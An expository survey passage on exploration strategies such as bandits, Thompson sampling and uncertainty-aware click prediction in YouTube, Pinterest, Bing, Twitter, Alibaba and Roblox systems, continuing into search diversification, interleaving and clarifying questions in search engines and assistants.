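*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube system in which the bandit is separate from the neural network. The network places users and videos in a common space, and a standard algorithm divides the users into 15,000 to 30,000 clusters. Each cluster gets a short list of promising new videos, and the bandit explores only those, which excludes most of the millions of possible pairings.

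Each user belongs to several nearby clusters, with a weight w for each. Ordinary LinUCB would need a large matrix for every video, with constant updates and inversions. Diag-LinUCB, the version that Yi and colleagues devised, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which leaves two running totals for each pairing of video and cluster. One, d, adds up the squared weights of the users who have seen the video, and the other, b, adds up their weighted rewards. The video's score is

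score = Σ w × b/d + α√(Σ w²/d)

summed over the user's clusters. For a user who belonged to a single cluster with a weight of 1, this would be the ordinary UCB rule within that cluster. The simplification ignores relationships between clusters, but it allows many machines to update the totals separately, at a rate of millions of updates a second.

Online Matching also limits exploration to a random 1% or 2% of traffic, which gets an exploratory video in a fixed position. The rest gets the videos that did well in the exploring traffic, with no bonus for uncertainty. In the larger version, satisfied engagement, YouTube's combined measure of activity and satisfaction, fell by 0.19% in the exploring traffic and rose by 0.15% in the rest. Averaged over all users, that loss is about 0.004%. Engagement with fresh videos rose by 8.33%.

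Half of all feedback reached the bandit within 45 minutes. When YouTube deliberately added another 20 minutes of delay, total rewards from the explored videos fell by nearly 12%, because the bandit kept showing weak videos until the results arrived.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups of users see videos from the same pool. If the test group's system explores and finds an excellent video by an unknown creator, the main ranker gains data on that video and starts recommending it to the control group too. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, but only the test group saw the poor recommendations that came with exploring. The test can therefore make exploration look useless or harmful even if it improves the service for everyone.

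The same leak occurs when both groups share a model. Guo, Naeff and colleagues measured it at Meta in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023), using an earlier bandit for short videos. The bandit added a UCB bonus to topics the system had rarely shown a given user. For the first three weeks, a single model trained on data from both groups. The test group played more videos at first, but its lead shrank. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the lead grew again, to at most about 0.5%.

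The fading lead alone could have been a novelty effect, with users trying unfamiliar topics and then losing interest. It is harder for a novelty effect to explain why the lead recovered after Guo and colleagues separated the models. By then, the test group was also rewatching more videos than the control group and skipping about the same number. But only the models were separated, and both groups still received videos from the same pool.

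Google's design, described in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), divides the videos as well as the users. With arms of 5%, for instance, the users in each arm can see only that arm's 5% of the videos, so a video that exploration discovers in one arm can't appear in the other. Google often keeps all of a creator's videos in the same arm, so that one video's success doesn't help the creator's other videos in the other arm. Because the numbers of users and videos shrink in proportion, each video has about as many potential viewers as it would if the system were running everywhere.

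Google can then compare the discoverable corpus of the two arms, which is the number of videos that exceed a threshold of positive interactions within a set number of days. The count excludes interactions that came directly from the exploration system, so it measures how many videos went on to succeed in the main recommender, where they competed with other videos.

Wang and colleagues used the design to test a slot reserved for new and little-seen videos. Thompson sampling chose ten candidates for the slot, using a beta posterior for each video's rate of clicks that led to at least ten seconds of viewing. The main ranker then picked one of the ten. Over a month, the number of videos with more than 1,000 impressions a day rose by 7.2%, and time spent on videos from small creators rose by 5.5%. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%. Creators in the test arm also uploaded more, and the difference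 grew during the month. An ordinary A/B test would have missed this response because every creator's videos would have been in both arms. The control arm had no reserved slot, so the results show the value of reserving one, not of Thompson sampling in particular.

In another experiment with the split design, Google found that exploration led to roughly 50% more videos later reaching high thresholds of positive interactions. This is strong evidence that an ordinary ranker overlooks many videos that would do well if people saw them. It doesn't show that users were better off, because viewing time is limited and these videos may have just drawn viewers away from others.

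Pinterest considered the split design but rejected it. Gudmundsson and colleagues say it would be too expensive to divide every collection of images, videos and products across three parts of the service. They also argue that a test on a small slice of the content can't accurately measure how exploration would affect users with access to everything. They add that people who see only a slice have a worse experience, which limits how many such tests a company can run at once.

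Pinterest instead runs ordinary A/B tests and counts engagement with items that have not yet clearly succeeded or failed. The control group still gets some of the benefit of exploration, which would make exploration look less effective than it is. Gudmundsson and colleagues think this effect is small, partly because an item is no longer counted once it has succeeded.

### Whether a larger stock of videos helps users

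To test how the discoverable corpus, the stock of videos that can find an audience, affects users' experience, Google hid randomly chosen videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. Google argues that because exploration enlarges this corpus and a smaller one harms users, exploration should help users over the long run.

If removing videos does harm, adding them plausibly helps, but the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the gain. Suppose each video's appeal to a certain person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person watches the most appealing of ten. On average, that video scores 0.91. Removing five at random lowers the average to 0.83, a loss of 0.08, while adding five to the original ten raises it to 0.94, a gain of 0.03. The loss is more than twice the gain, even though the added videos are, on average, as good as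 the ones removed.

The videos that exploration adds may well be worth less than that. Random removal takes away some established favourites and some videos from creators the user already follows. Exploration mostly adds videos that the ranker had passed over, and some of those will be close substitutes for videos people already had. Exploration also continually produces some poor recommendations, which a removal test doesn't measure. But four weeks may be too short to capture slow benefits, such as creators uploading more because they can find an audience.

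Pinterest's long-running holdout is a better test of one part of the argument. The holdout group sees no content created after the experiment began. Pinterest randomly removes the same amount of content from the comparison group, so that both groups have the same amount to choose from. The remaining difference shows that fresh content is worth more than an equal amount of mostly older content. The comparison group had more successful sessions, and in 2025 it had 18.5% more shopping sessions.

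The benefit to sessions overall was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. During this period, Pinterest was improving its exploration, reducing its models' bias against new items and improving the models' inputs. The larger benefit is consistent with better exploration making new content more valuable, but the holdout can't separate the effects of these changes. A complete freeze on new content also differs from the realistic alternative, a recommender that finds some good new items without deliberately exploring.

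Online Matching provides the most direct evidence of a gain, because YouTube added discovered videos instead of removing videos. Over several weeks, the number of daily active users was 0.04% higher with the system than in a group without it. That is a small effect, although retention is hard to change and 0.04% of YouTube's audience is many people. The estimate may be too low, since the group without the system could still see videos that the system had helped to make popular. The estimate may also include some benefit from having another source of fresh candidate videos.

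### Whether exploration widens exposure

Exploration can give more videos an audience without making any one person's feed more varied. If the system replaces one familiar creator in each of a million people's feeds with an unknown one, choosing a different creator for each person, a million creators gain a viewer, but each feed still shows the same number of creators.

Most of the evidence is about creators and videos. Wang and colleagues' reserved slot helped small creators, and Online Matching increased the number of videos that reached each level of impressions but reduced engagement by 0.05%. At Pinterest, the number of content providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year, though this is a comparison over time, not an experiment.

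There is less evidence about how exploration affects individual users. Google's neural linear bandit raised the number of topics per user by 1.25%, and Guo and colleagues also found that their bandit recommended more topics to each person. That increase shrank as the system's uncertainty about people's tastes fell, and grew again once the test group had its own model. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2021) argues that exploration can improve people's experience fairly quickly, and identifies serendipity as the quality that matters most in the long run.

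A test on the YouTube Music home page gives reason for caution. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to promote new or unfamiliar music, mostly over two weeks with millions of daily visitors in each arm. One method added an uncertainty estimate to the network's last layer and boosted uncertain items. It used a relative of the neural linear bandit whose training tries to keep unlike inputs apart, which should reduce the blind spot described earlier. Another method, a bias tower, learned how much an item's position on the page affected clicks and removed that influence from the rankings, without estimating uncertainty.

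| Change to the ranker | Engagement with day-old releases | Engagement with music new to the listener | Artist diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain items boosted | +7.75% | No clear change | −0.95% |
| Uncertainty estimated but not used in ranking | +5.32% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias tower | No clear change | +4.70% | +0.79% |

Boosting uncertain items gave new releases the largest lift of any method, but artist diversity fell and the most popular items remained nearly as dominant. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that the model was most uncertain about items with little history, mainly new releases. A twenty-year-old album that is new to a particular listener may have plenty of data from other people, so the model is fairly certain about it and does not explore it. The bias tower did more to introduce people to unfamiliar music, but it reduced engagement with releases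 from the past week by 3.39%.

Even the lift for new releases may have little to do with exploration. Most of it appeared when the network learned to estimate uncertainty but the ranker ignored the estimate. Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain this, but suggest that the additional training task may have changed what the rest of the network learned. The boost added another 2.4 percentage points, which is within the range that chance could produce. A flat boost for recent releases, with no uncertainty estimate, did even worse. It gave new releases more impressions for a few days, but then other parts of the system reacted to the lack of clicks and cancelled the effect.

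A recommender can also broaden people's viewing without estimating its uncertainty. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to reason about what a viewer might want to watch next. In live tests lasting several weeks on a short-video service with about 100 million users, exposure to distinct videos rose by 0.51% and watch time by 0.53%.

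## Bayesian click prediction and exploration in advertising

Advertising companies adopted uncertainty estimates early. Microsoft put a Bayesian click predictor into its search engine, Bing, in 2009, long before Meta tried the epinet on Facebook Reels. New ads, like new videos, constantly arrive with no record of clicks. But a wrong prediction about an ad also costs somebody money immediately, because search engines use predicted click rates to decide which ads appear and what advertisers pay.

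### How an auction uses a click prediction

Advertisers bid on keywords, and each bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. When someone types a matching query, the search engine multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted click rate and ranks the ads by the result, which is roughly the revenue it expects from showing each one. In the usual design, the generalised second-price auction, an advertiser whose ad gets a click pays just enough to have kept its position:

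price per click = (next ad's bid × next ad's predicted click rate) / own predicted click rate

Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (2010), in *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*, give a simplified example:

| Ad | Bid | Predicted click rate | Bid × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | $0.10 |
| B | $2.00 | 4% | $0.08 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | $0.05 |

Ad A comes first, and its advertiser pays $0.08/0.10 = $0.80 per click. Ad B's advertiser pays $0.05/0.04 = $1.25. If the search engine wrongly predicted a 7% click rate for A, B would take the top position. If it predicted 20%, A would stay on top, but its advertiser would pay only $0.40. An error about B also changes the price for A. If the search engine predicted 4.8% for B, A's advertiser would pay $0.96.

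The predictions therefore need to be calibrated: ads with a predicted click rate of 2% should get clicks on about 2% of their showings. A feed that ranked by a single prediction would need only the right order. Doubling every prediction would do no harm in this simple auction, because the price formula divides one prediction by another. Uneven errors do cause harm, and errors are usually largest for new ads.

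### AdPredictor

Microsoft held an internal competition to find a better click predictor for Bing. AdPredictor tied for first place, won the next round on accuracy, and had replaced the old system by the summer of 2009. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010) report in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* that AdPredictor was handling all of Bing's search advertising.

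AdPredictor describes each showing of an ad by dozens of features, such as the ad's identity, its position on the page and how closely the query matches the keyword. Each possible value of a feature has a weight. An ordinary regression stores one number for that weight, but AdPredictor stores a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To make a prediction, it adds up the means and variances for the feature values that apply:

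M = Σμᵢ

S = √(β² + Σσᵢ²)

predicted click rate = Φ(M/S)

Here the probit link Φ turns any number into a probability, the area under a standard bell curve to the left of that number. The constant β represents the chance variation in clicks.

After each showing, the model updates every weight it used. Let y be 1 if the user clicked and −1 if not, and let t = yM/S. The update needs two quantities, v = φ(t)/Φ(t) and u = v(v + t), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The less probable the outcome was, the larger v is. Then

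new μᵢ = μᵢ + y × (σᵢ²/S) × v

new σᵢ² = σᵢ² × (1 − (σᵢ²/S²) × u)

A click raises the weights and no click lowers them. The weights change more when the outcome is surprising, and the most uncertain weights change the most.

In a simple example, a showing has just two features and β = 1. The first feature, an exact match between query and keyword, is familiar and has a mean of −2.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second, the identity of a new ad, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.2. Then M = −2.2 and S = 1.1, so the predicted click rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If the user clicks, v is 2.37 and u is 0.89. The new ad's mean rises by 0.43 and its variance falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The mean for an exact match rises by only 0.02, a twentieth as much. The predicted click rate for the next such showing is 5.4%. Without the click, it would have fallen to 2.2%.

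The uncertainty also raises the first prediction. With the same means and no variance, the predicted rate would have been 1.4%. The extra 0.9 percentage points come from averaging over the new ad's plausible rates, some of which are much higher than 1.4%, rather than from an exploration bonus.

After every ad impression, AdPredictor approximates the exact posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, so it only has to store two numbers for each one. Bing needed a method that used little computation and memory because it had to respond to each request within 100 milliseconds, and a feature such as user identity can have billions of values.

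Microsoft compared AdPredictor with naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats every feature as independent evidence. An ad's advertiser, account and campaign overlap heavily, so naive Bayes counts much the same evidence several times and makes predictions that are too extreme. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues point out in their slides that rescaling the predictions to match observed click rates can repair calibration but not ranking, because it never changes which of two ads has the higher prediction.

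The slides also list a "natural exploration mode" among AdPredictor's advantages, since the model tracks the uncertainty of each prediction. Still, Microsoft chose AdPredictor for its accuracy, and the live results that Graepel and colleagues set out to report concern prediction. The immediate benefit of the variances was in setting how fast the model learned about each feature.

### Exploring with ads at Yahoo, Twitter and Alibaba

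Much of the early evidence for Thompson sampling in advertising comes from a simulation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011). The simulation used 66,373 real ads and real page visits from Yahoo, but generated the clicks from a formula adapted from one fitted to real clicks. After each simulated hour of about 13,000 visits, the system updated a logistic regression that had a normal distribution for each weight. The table gives each rule's regret over four days at its best setting.

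| Rule | Click-rate regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% |
| LinUCB | 4.14% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.98% |
| No exploration | 5.00% |
| Random ads | 31.95% |

Random choice performed so poorly that epsilon-greedy gained almost nothing from its exploration. The rule that never explored did fairly well, perhaps because visits differed enough to bring up a variety of ads anyway. The best Thompson sampler used a posterior with half the proper standard deviation, so it explored less than the theory prescribes.

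The simulation favored methods that rely on uncertainty estimates because it generated clicks from a logistic regression, the same type of formula that the system was fitting. As expected, the model's 95% intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time, but real users' clicks don't follow a logistic regression. The reward was the number of clicks and did not include bids or prices.

Twitter tried exploration on live traffic with a neural network, as described in *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena and colleagues, 2020). The system used dropout in one late layer to make 100 predictions for each ad, and ranked ads by the fifth-highest prediction. This upper confidence bound was too high to use as a click rate and caused problems in other components of the ad system. Twitter multiplied every score by a constant to bring the rates down. That keeps the ads in the same order, but it can't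 restore calibration for individual ads, because the bound overestimates the click rate by more when the model is less certain.

The A/B test ran for two weeks with 2% of traffic in each arm. Twitter served 2% more ads with the exploring model, but revenue was flat and product metrics showed no direct gain. Taken at face value, these figures mean each ad earned about 2% less. The exploring model learned more, however. On a sample of randomly served ads, it predicted clicks slightly better than the production model, even though its architecture had done slightly worse in offline tests. The Twitter team hoped that better predictions would increase revenue later, but two weeks was too short to find out. They also left the pricing rules unchanged and suggested that an exploring system may need different ones.

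Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had a much better result. In *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2021) put a Gaussian process on top of a deep click model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs get similar outputs and uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Computing it exactly is far too slow, so the system summarises the data with a small set of learned reference points, which takes about as much computation as one more network layer. For each ad, the system draws a click rate from the posterior and multiplies it by the bid.

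In a two-week test in October 2020, the system raised revenue by 8.0% over Alibaba's previous production method. Alibaba had built a mechanism to stop each test group's model from learning from the other group's data, which removes one of the leaks described earlier. The company then used the system for the main traffic in one of the busiest parts of its shopping site Taobao during that year's Double 11 festival. However, the test didn't compare the new model with and without exploration. In replays of Yahoo's news data, the Gaussian process model beat an ordinary network even when neither explored, so some of the 8.0% may come from better predictions.

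Of the two exploration rules, upper confidence bounds did better than Thompson sampling in Twitter's offline simulation but worse in Alibaba's replay. A likely reason is that upper confidence bounds need fast updates, as Basilico points out. Twitter's simulated model was updated after every 20 users, while Alibaba's was updated only once every 80,000 log entries. In a separate simulation by Chapelle and Li with ten items, the regret of the upper confidence bound was 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling when feedback was immediate and 3.82 times when it arrived every 1,000 steps.

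### Choosing among ad variants at Roblox

Generative AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of the same ad, called creatives, and each version gets only a few showings. The games platform Roblox now uses Thompson sampling to shortlist creatives. *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage that scores every eligible creative and passes the shortlist to the slower model that ranks ads for each user. The reward is a play, meaning the user enters the advertised game.

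A new creative borrows from the record of its campaign, the campaign borrows from the game, the game from the audience segment, and the segment from the platform average. At each level the estimate is

estimated rate = (κμ + plays) / (κ + showings)

where μ is the estimate from the level above and κ is the number of showings at which a creative's own record counts as much as its campaign's. Roblox calculates κ from past logs:

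κ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates among creatives in the same campaign. If the campaign's rate is 2% and its creatives' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points, κ is about 500. A creative with 4 plays from 100 showings then gets an estimate of (10 + 4)/600, or 2.3%, compared with its raw rate of 4%. This method estimates the strength of the prior from the logs, whereas the earlier examples assumed it.

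For each creative, the system draws once from a beta distribution with that mean. In a replay of Roblox's traffic, the shortlist raised the predicted play rate by 8.14%, compared with 2.80% for a random shortlist of the same size. Predicted plays are weaker evidence than a count of actual plays. The shortlist added 0.2% to serving time. Roblox put the system into production after a live A/B test.

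### Who pays for exploration

When advertisers pay per click, a new advertiser pays nothing for showings that don't get a click. In the auction above, with a single ad slot, a new ad, D, bids $2.00 and has a true click rate of 2%. If Thompson sampling draws 6% for D, D scores $0.12 and beats A. D then pays $0.10/0.06 = $1.67 per click, or 3.3 cents per showing on average. Ad A would have brought in 8 cents. The platform loses the difference, A loses a showing, and the user sees an ad they are a fifth as likely to click.

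If the draw is 4.5% instead, D's score is $0.09 and it finishes second. The user still sees A, but A now pays $0.90 per click instead of $0.80. The platform earns more per click but gets no new data about D, because D wasn't shown.

Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, found that this second effect can be large. They studied a leading Asian app store that sells one sponsored slot per search, charges per install and uses Thompson sampling to learn how often each ad leads to an install. They used its auction records to estimate what each install is worth to advertisers, then calculated what would have happened with different priors for new ads. The median new ad had an install rate of 0.13%. The prior that created the most total value had a mean of 0.2%, which is slightly optimistic, as bandit theory would suggest. The prior that earned the platform the most had a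 mean of 10%, about 77 times the median, and brought in roughly 32% more revenue.

The extra revenue came mainly from auctions in which the new ad finished second and pushed up the winner's price. The gain was largest for keywords with a dominant advertiser and weak competition. Upper confidence bounds raised revenue by about another 25%, because they give every uncertain ad an inflated score. These figures come from a model of bidding rather than a live test, and advertisers might bid less once they noticed. But Rashid and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for bidders who look ahead. A platform that inflates the scores of new ads and calls it exploration may therefore also be doing it to raise revenue, and advertisers would struggle to tell from outside.

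The harm to users depends heavily on the exploration rule. In an earlier Twitter test, epsilon-greedy doubled the rate at which people dismissed ads or reacted negatively in other ways. The uncertainty-based system did not raise it, probably because it explored only ads that had a reasonable chance of appealing to the user. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) proposes protecting users by keeping the top positions for proven ads and exploring further down the page. On a platform with 30 slots, a cautious setting would reserve the first 20, but the system would learn more slowly.

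Alibaba reported that "social welfare" rose by 8.2% in its test. The term comes from auction theory and means the total value advertisers receive, which Alibaba calculates from clicks and bids. It excludes users' gains and losses.

### Google's ad blindness experiments

Every system in this section models uncertainty about whether a click, a play or an install will follow, but none represents uncertainty about the objective itself. Graepel and colleagues acknowledge that the parties have different, even contradictory goals: advertisers want a return on their spending, search engines want revenue, and users want relevant ads that help with their search. Yet the user's interests enter the basic score only through the probability of a click. Graepel and colleagues also note that users see an advertiser's page only after clicking, and that a poor page may make them less willing to click in future.

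Google has measured this kind of effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, use "ads blindness" for people becoming less inclined to click on ads and "sightedness" for them becoming more inclined. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate either change, even if it runs for months. If one group sees more ads than the other, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with any change in habits, and the immediate effect is usually much larger.

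Google first solved this by showing both groups identical ads after the test ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during the test. This worked but took months to produce results. The second solution compared two groups while the test was still running. One group saw the new version every day. The other was drawn at random each day from people who normally saw the old version, and was shown the new version for that day. The groups therefore differed only in their past experience. If the long-exposed group clicked at a rate of 3.8% and the fresh group at 4.0%, for example, the new version would have reduced people's willingness to click by 5%.

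*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at about the same learning rate each time. It attributes this shift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. A short test may show that more ads increase revenue, but the loss from people learning to ignore them comes later.

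In 2011 Google changed the ranking function in its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and says both users and the business benefited.

Google's researchers suspected that short-term revenue was a poor target, designed experiments to check, and used the results to rewrite the formula. This changed the objective, but the change did not come from an uncertainty model. A click predictor like AdPredictor could not have been used to find this problem, since even perfect knowledge of today's click rates would not show how today's ads will affect clicks in three months.

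The experiments tracked people by browser cookies, so those who often delete their cookies would have dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that this flaw would not explain why ad quality predicts the results so well. A more serious limitation is that the experiments still measured clicks on ads. The method can detect dissatisfaction that makes people click less, but it would miss an ad that people regret clicking and click again anyway. It is also slow, since each study typically takes about three months and yields one data point. Because that data point is an average over a whole population, the method can help choose a formula for everyone but can't show what a particular person wants.

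## Search engines and assistants facing ambiguous requests

A feed or an ad system has to infer what a person wants from their past behaviour. A search engine also has a request in the person's own words, though often a very short one. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car maker, the animal or the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team. The engine therefore needs a probability for each intent, meaning each thing the person might be trying to find, for example 60% for the car maker, 30% for the animal and 10% for the team. It can hedge by showing results for several intents, learn from clicks which results people prefer, or ask people what they mean.

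### Hedging across intents

A ranker that scored every page separately would fill the top of the list with cars, because a good page about the car is more likely to satisfy a random searcher than an equally good page about the animal. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, score the results as a set instead. Their objective is the probability that a searcher finds at least one useful result:

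P(S) = Σ P(c) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d, c)))

Here S is the set of results, P(c) is the probability of intent c, and V(d, c) is the probability that page d satisfies someone with that intent. The product over the pages in S is the probability that none of them satisfies that person, and the sum averages over intents.

Finding the best set exactly takes too much computation, so the method adds one page at a time, always picking the page that raises P(S) the most. Suppose each page satisfies 80% of the people who want its topic and nobody else. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of page would add at each position.

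| Position | Car | Animal | Team | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | Car |
| 2 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 8.0 | Animal |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 | Car |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.0 | Team |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 | Animal |

The first car page satisfies most people who wanted the car. Among those still looking, 58% want the animal and 23% want the car, so the second result should be about the animal. These five results satisfy 94.4% of searchers, whereas five car pages would satisfy just under 60%.

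The second result should sometimes serve the same intent as the first. If each page satisfied only 30% of the people who wanted its topic, another car page would add 12.6 points, while an animal page would add 9. In this example, the animal page is the better second result only when each page satisfies more than half of the people who want its topic.

Picking one page at a time gives the best possible set if each page serves a single intent. When pages serve several intents, the set always reaches at least 63% of the maximum.

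Agrawal and colleagues used the method to reorder results from a commercial search engine. In one test, crowd workers chose the meaning they associated with each of 200 queries and then rated the results. Workers disagreed about the meaning of more than 70% of the queries, though the sample included only queries with at least three possible topics. Reordering raised the score of the top five results from 0.860 to 0.869 on a quality measure averaged over intents. This small gain is based on ratings from people who had not typed the queries themselves.

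The objective also assumes that one useful result is enough. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for someone who wants to compare several opinions of a product.

### Comparing two rankings in one list

Clicks can show whether a new ranking is better than the old one, but an ordinary A/B test needs a lot of traffic. People differ greatly in how likely they are to click or buy, and those differences can hide a small improvement. Interleaving reduces this problem by mixing the two rankings into one list, so each person chooses among results from both.

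*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of interleaving in which two rankings take turns adding results to a shared list. Suppose the old ranking is a, b, c, d, e and the new one is b, c, a, f, g, and a coin flip lets the old ranking go first. The old ranking adds a and the new one adds b. Both now have c as their next unused result, so c joins the list without being assigned to either ranking. The old ranking then adds d and the new one adds f.

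The user sees a, b, c, d, f. A booking of a or d counts for the old ranking, b or f for the new one, and c for neither. Over many searches, the coin flip cancels the advantage of being higher on the page.

With interleaving, Airbnb needed about a fiftieth as much traffic as an A/B test with the same statistical power, so a comparison would take 100,000 searches instead of five million. Needing less traffic matters a great deal to Airbnb, whose users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking. The company uses interleaving to pick promising rankings, then compares them in an ordinary A/B test. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity from a related method.

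A duelling bandit uses such comparisons to explore. It repeatedly chooses two options, observes which wins and adjusts its later choices. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) considers a fixed set of options, such as several rankings. Regret depends on how often the best option would beat the ones shown, and the paper's algorithm keeps regret within a constant factor of the lowest possible. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims) extends the idea to a ranking formula with adjustable weights. The system compares the current formula with a slightly altered one and moves towards the altered formula if it wins.

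A duelling bandit doesn't need a numerical value for each click, which avoids part of the problem of choosing weights. But it still treats the ranking that attracts more clicks as better. If one ranking favours pages with misleading titles, it may win many comparisons without helping anyone, and interleaving will pick it as the winner faster than an A/B test would.

### Yandex's exploration of new pages

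Search engines have the same feedback loop as feeds. *Method and system of processing a search query* (Vorobev, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018), a patent held by the Russian search company Yandex, explains that a ranking stops changing once people like most of its top results, because further clicks only confirm them.

Yandex's remedy is to place a limited number of little-seen pages near the top of the results. One model uses a page's content to predict how likely the page is to satisfy the query, and a second model predicts the size of the first model's error. One version of the method combines these predictions into an upper confidence bound.

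The method also needs a rule for interpreting missing clicks. Someone who clicks the fourth result has probably seen the first three, so the method counts those as rejected. The person may not have seen the fifth. Counting every unclicked result as rejected would unfairly penalise results low on the list, so the method can instead ignore the fifth result or estimate the chance that the person saw it.

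Vorobev and colleagues accept that exploration may make results worse for a while, but it doesn't always. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (Yankov, 2015), an offline analysis at Microsoft, found that Thompson sampling could sometimes raise the click rate even during exploration. Zoghi (2016) improved on a commercial search engine's ranking by adding modest exploration and using clicks to learn which of two pages people preferred. The clicks were real, but this study also relied on recorded data.

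Exploration has another drawback that a click model can miss. In *Selective Exploration of Commercial Documents in Web Search*, Shishkin, Gladkikh and Vorobev (2016) point out that people get used to finding certain sites in certain places, so moving those sites confuses people and makes their clicks harder to interpret. Yandex's raters grade pages as Perfect, Excellent, Good, Fair or Bad, and their method concentrates exploration on pages similar to the Good ones. The best-known sites then mostly stay where they are, and the engine rarely tries out poor pages. In tests on real user feedback, the method worked better than standard bandit rankings.

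### When a question is worth its cost

Instead of waiting for clicks, an engine can ask. A simple rule is to ask when this quantity is positive:

value of asking = expected satisfaction after the reply − expected satisfaction now − cost of the question

In the "jaguar" example, a smart speaker that reads out one answer would satisfy 48% of people by guessing that they mean the car. If it asked first and everyone replied, it would satisfy 80%, a gain of 32 points. For people willing to look through five results on a web page, the diversified list already satisfies 94.4%, so asking could add only about 5.6 points. If the effort of replying is as bad for users as losing 10 points of satisfaction, the web page should not ask, and the speaker should ask only if at least about a third of people would reply.

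Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that high-quality clarifying questions improved people's performance and satisfaction, while low- and medium-quality ones did harm. A search engine therefore has to predict how good its question will be as well as how ambiguous the query is. Sekulić (2021) notes that choosing a question can be treated as predicting engagement, which is easier to measure than quality but may favour questions that are merely tempting to click.

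### Bing's clarification panes

Microsoft added clarification panes to Bing in 2019 or shortly before. A pane appears above the results for some queries and offers up to five clickable answers, each starting a more specific search. The ordinary results remain below, so people who don't want to answer lose only a little time and screen space.

Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, compared two versions of the clarification pane for a week, each with 2.5 million users. One version showed a clarifying question above the answers, and the other showed the fixed title "select one to refine your search". The question raised the click rate by 48.57%. This is good evidence that wording matters, but both groups had a pane, so the test doesn't show whether having one helped people find what they wanted.

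In a separate study, 24 participants used the search engine for two weeks and gave the panes 9.14 out of 10. Some said the questions made them more confident that the engine understood them, but that confidence is a benefit only if the engine did understand them.

A larger study of Bing's logs, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), examined 74.6 million showings of the panes to see when people use them. It separated ambiguous queries, which have several meanings, from faceted ones, which have one meaning but several aspects. "Jaguar" is ambiguous, while "headaches" is faceted, since the person may want causes or treatments. Panes for faceted queries had 1.52 times the average click rate, while those for ambiguous queries had only 0.70 times. A likely reason is that one meaning usually dominates an ambiguous query and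 the top result already covers it. Web search engines may therefore have the least need to ask about queries like "jaguar", even though these are the standard example of queries that need clarification.

People who used a pane showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing users overall. Dissatisfaction meant quickly leaving a result or rewording the query soon afterwards. The panes may not have caused the difference, because the comparison was not an experiment. Bing showed panes only for certain queries, and people who chose to click one may have been easier to satisfy anyway.

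In *MIMICS*, Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020) released a sample of 414,362 queries from September 2019, each with one pane. Only 71,188 of the panes, about 17%, received any clicks, but the researchers chose the sample for variety, so this isn't Bing's overall rate. About 95% of the panes used the fixed title instead of a question, even though questions did much better in the week-long test. Good panes may be hard to produce partly because the answers often leave out a possible intent. Trained raters in the log study judged only 6.4% of panes Good overall and 86.5% Fair, often for that reason.

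### Assistants that ask before answering

An assistant built on a large language model usually gives one answer, so it is more like a smart speaker than a page of search results. It may also spend minutes on a task, and that time is wasted if it misreads the request. At its launch in February 2025, OpenAI's deep research tool typically asked a few questions before starting a search that could take up to half an hour. OpenAI's shopping research feature, launched that November, asked about things like budget before comparing products. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a wider move among assistants towards asking for more context before recommending something.

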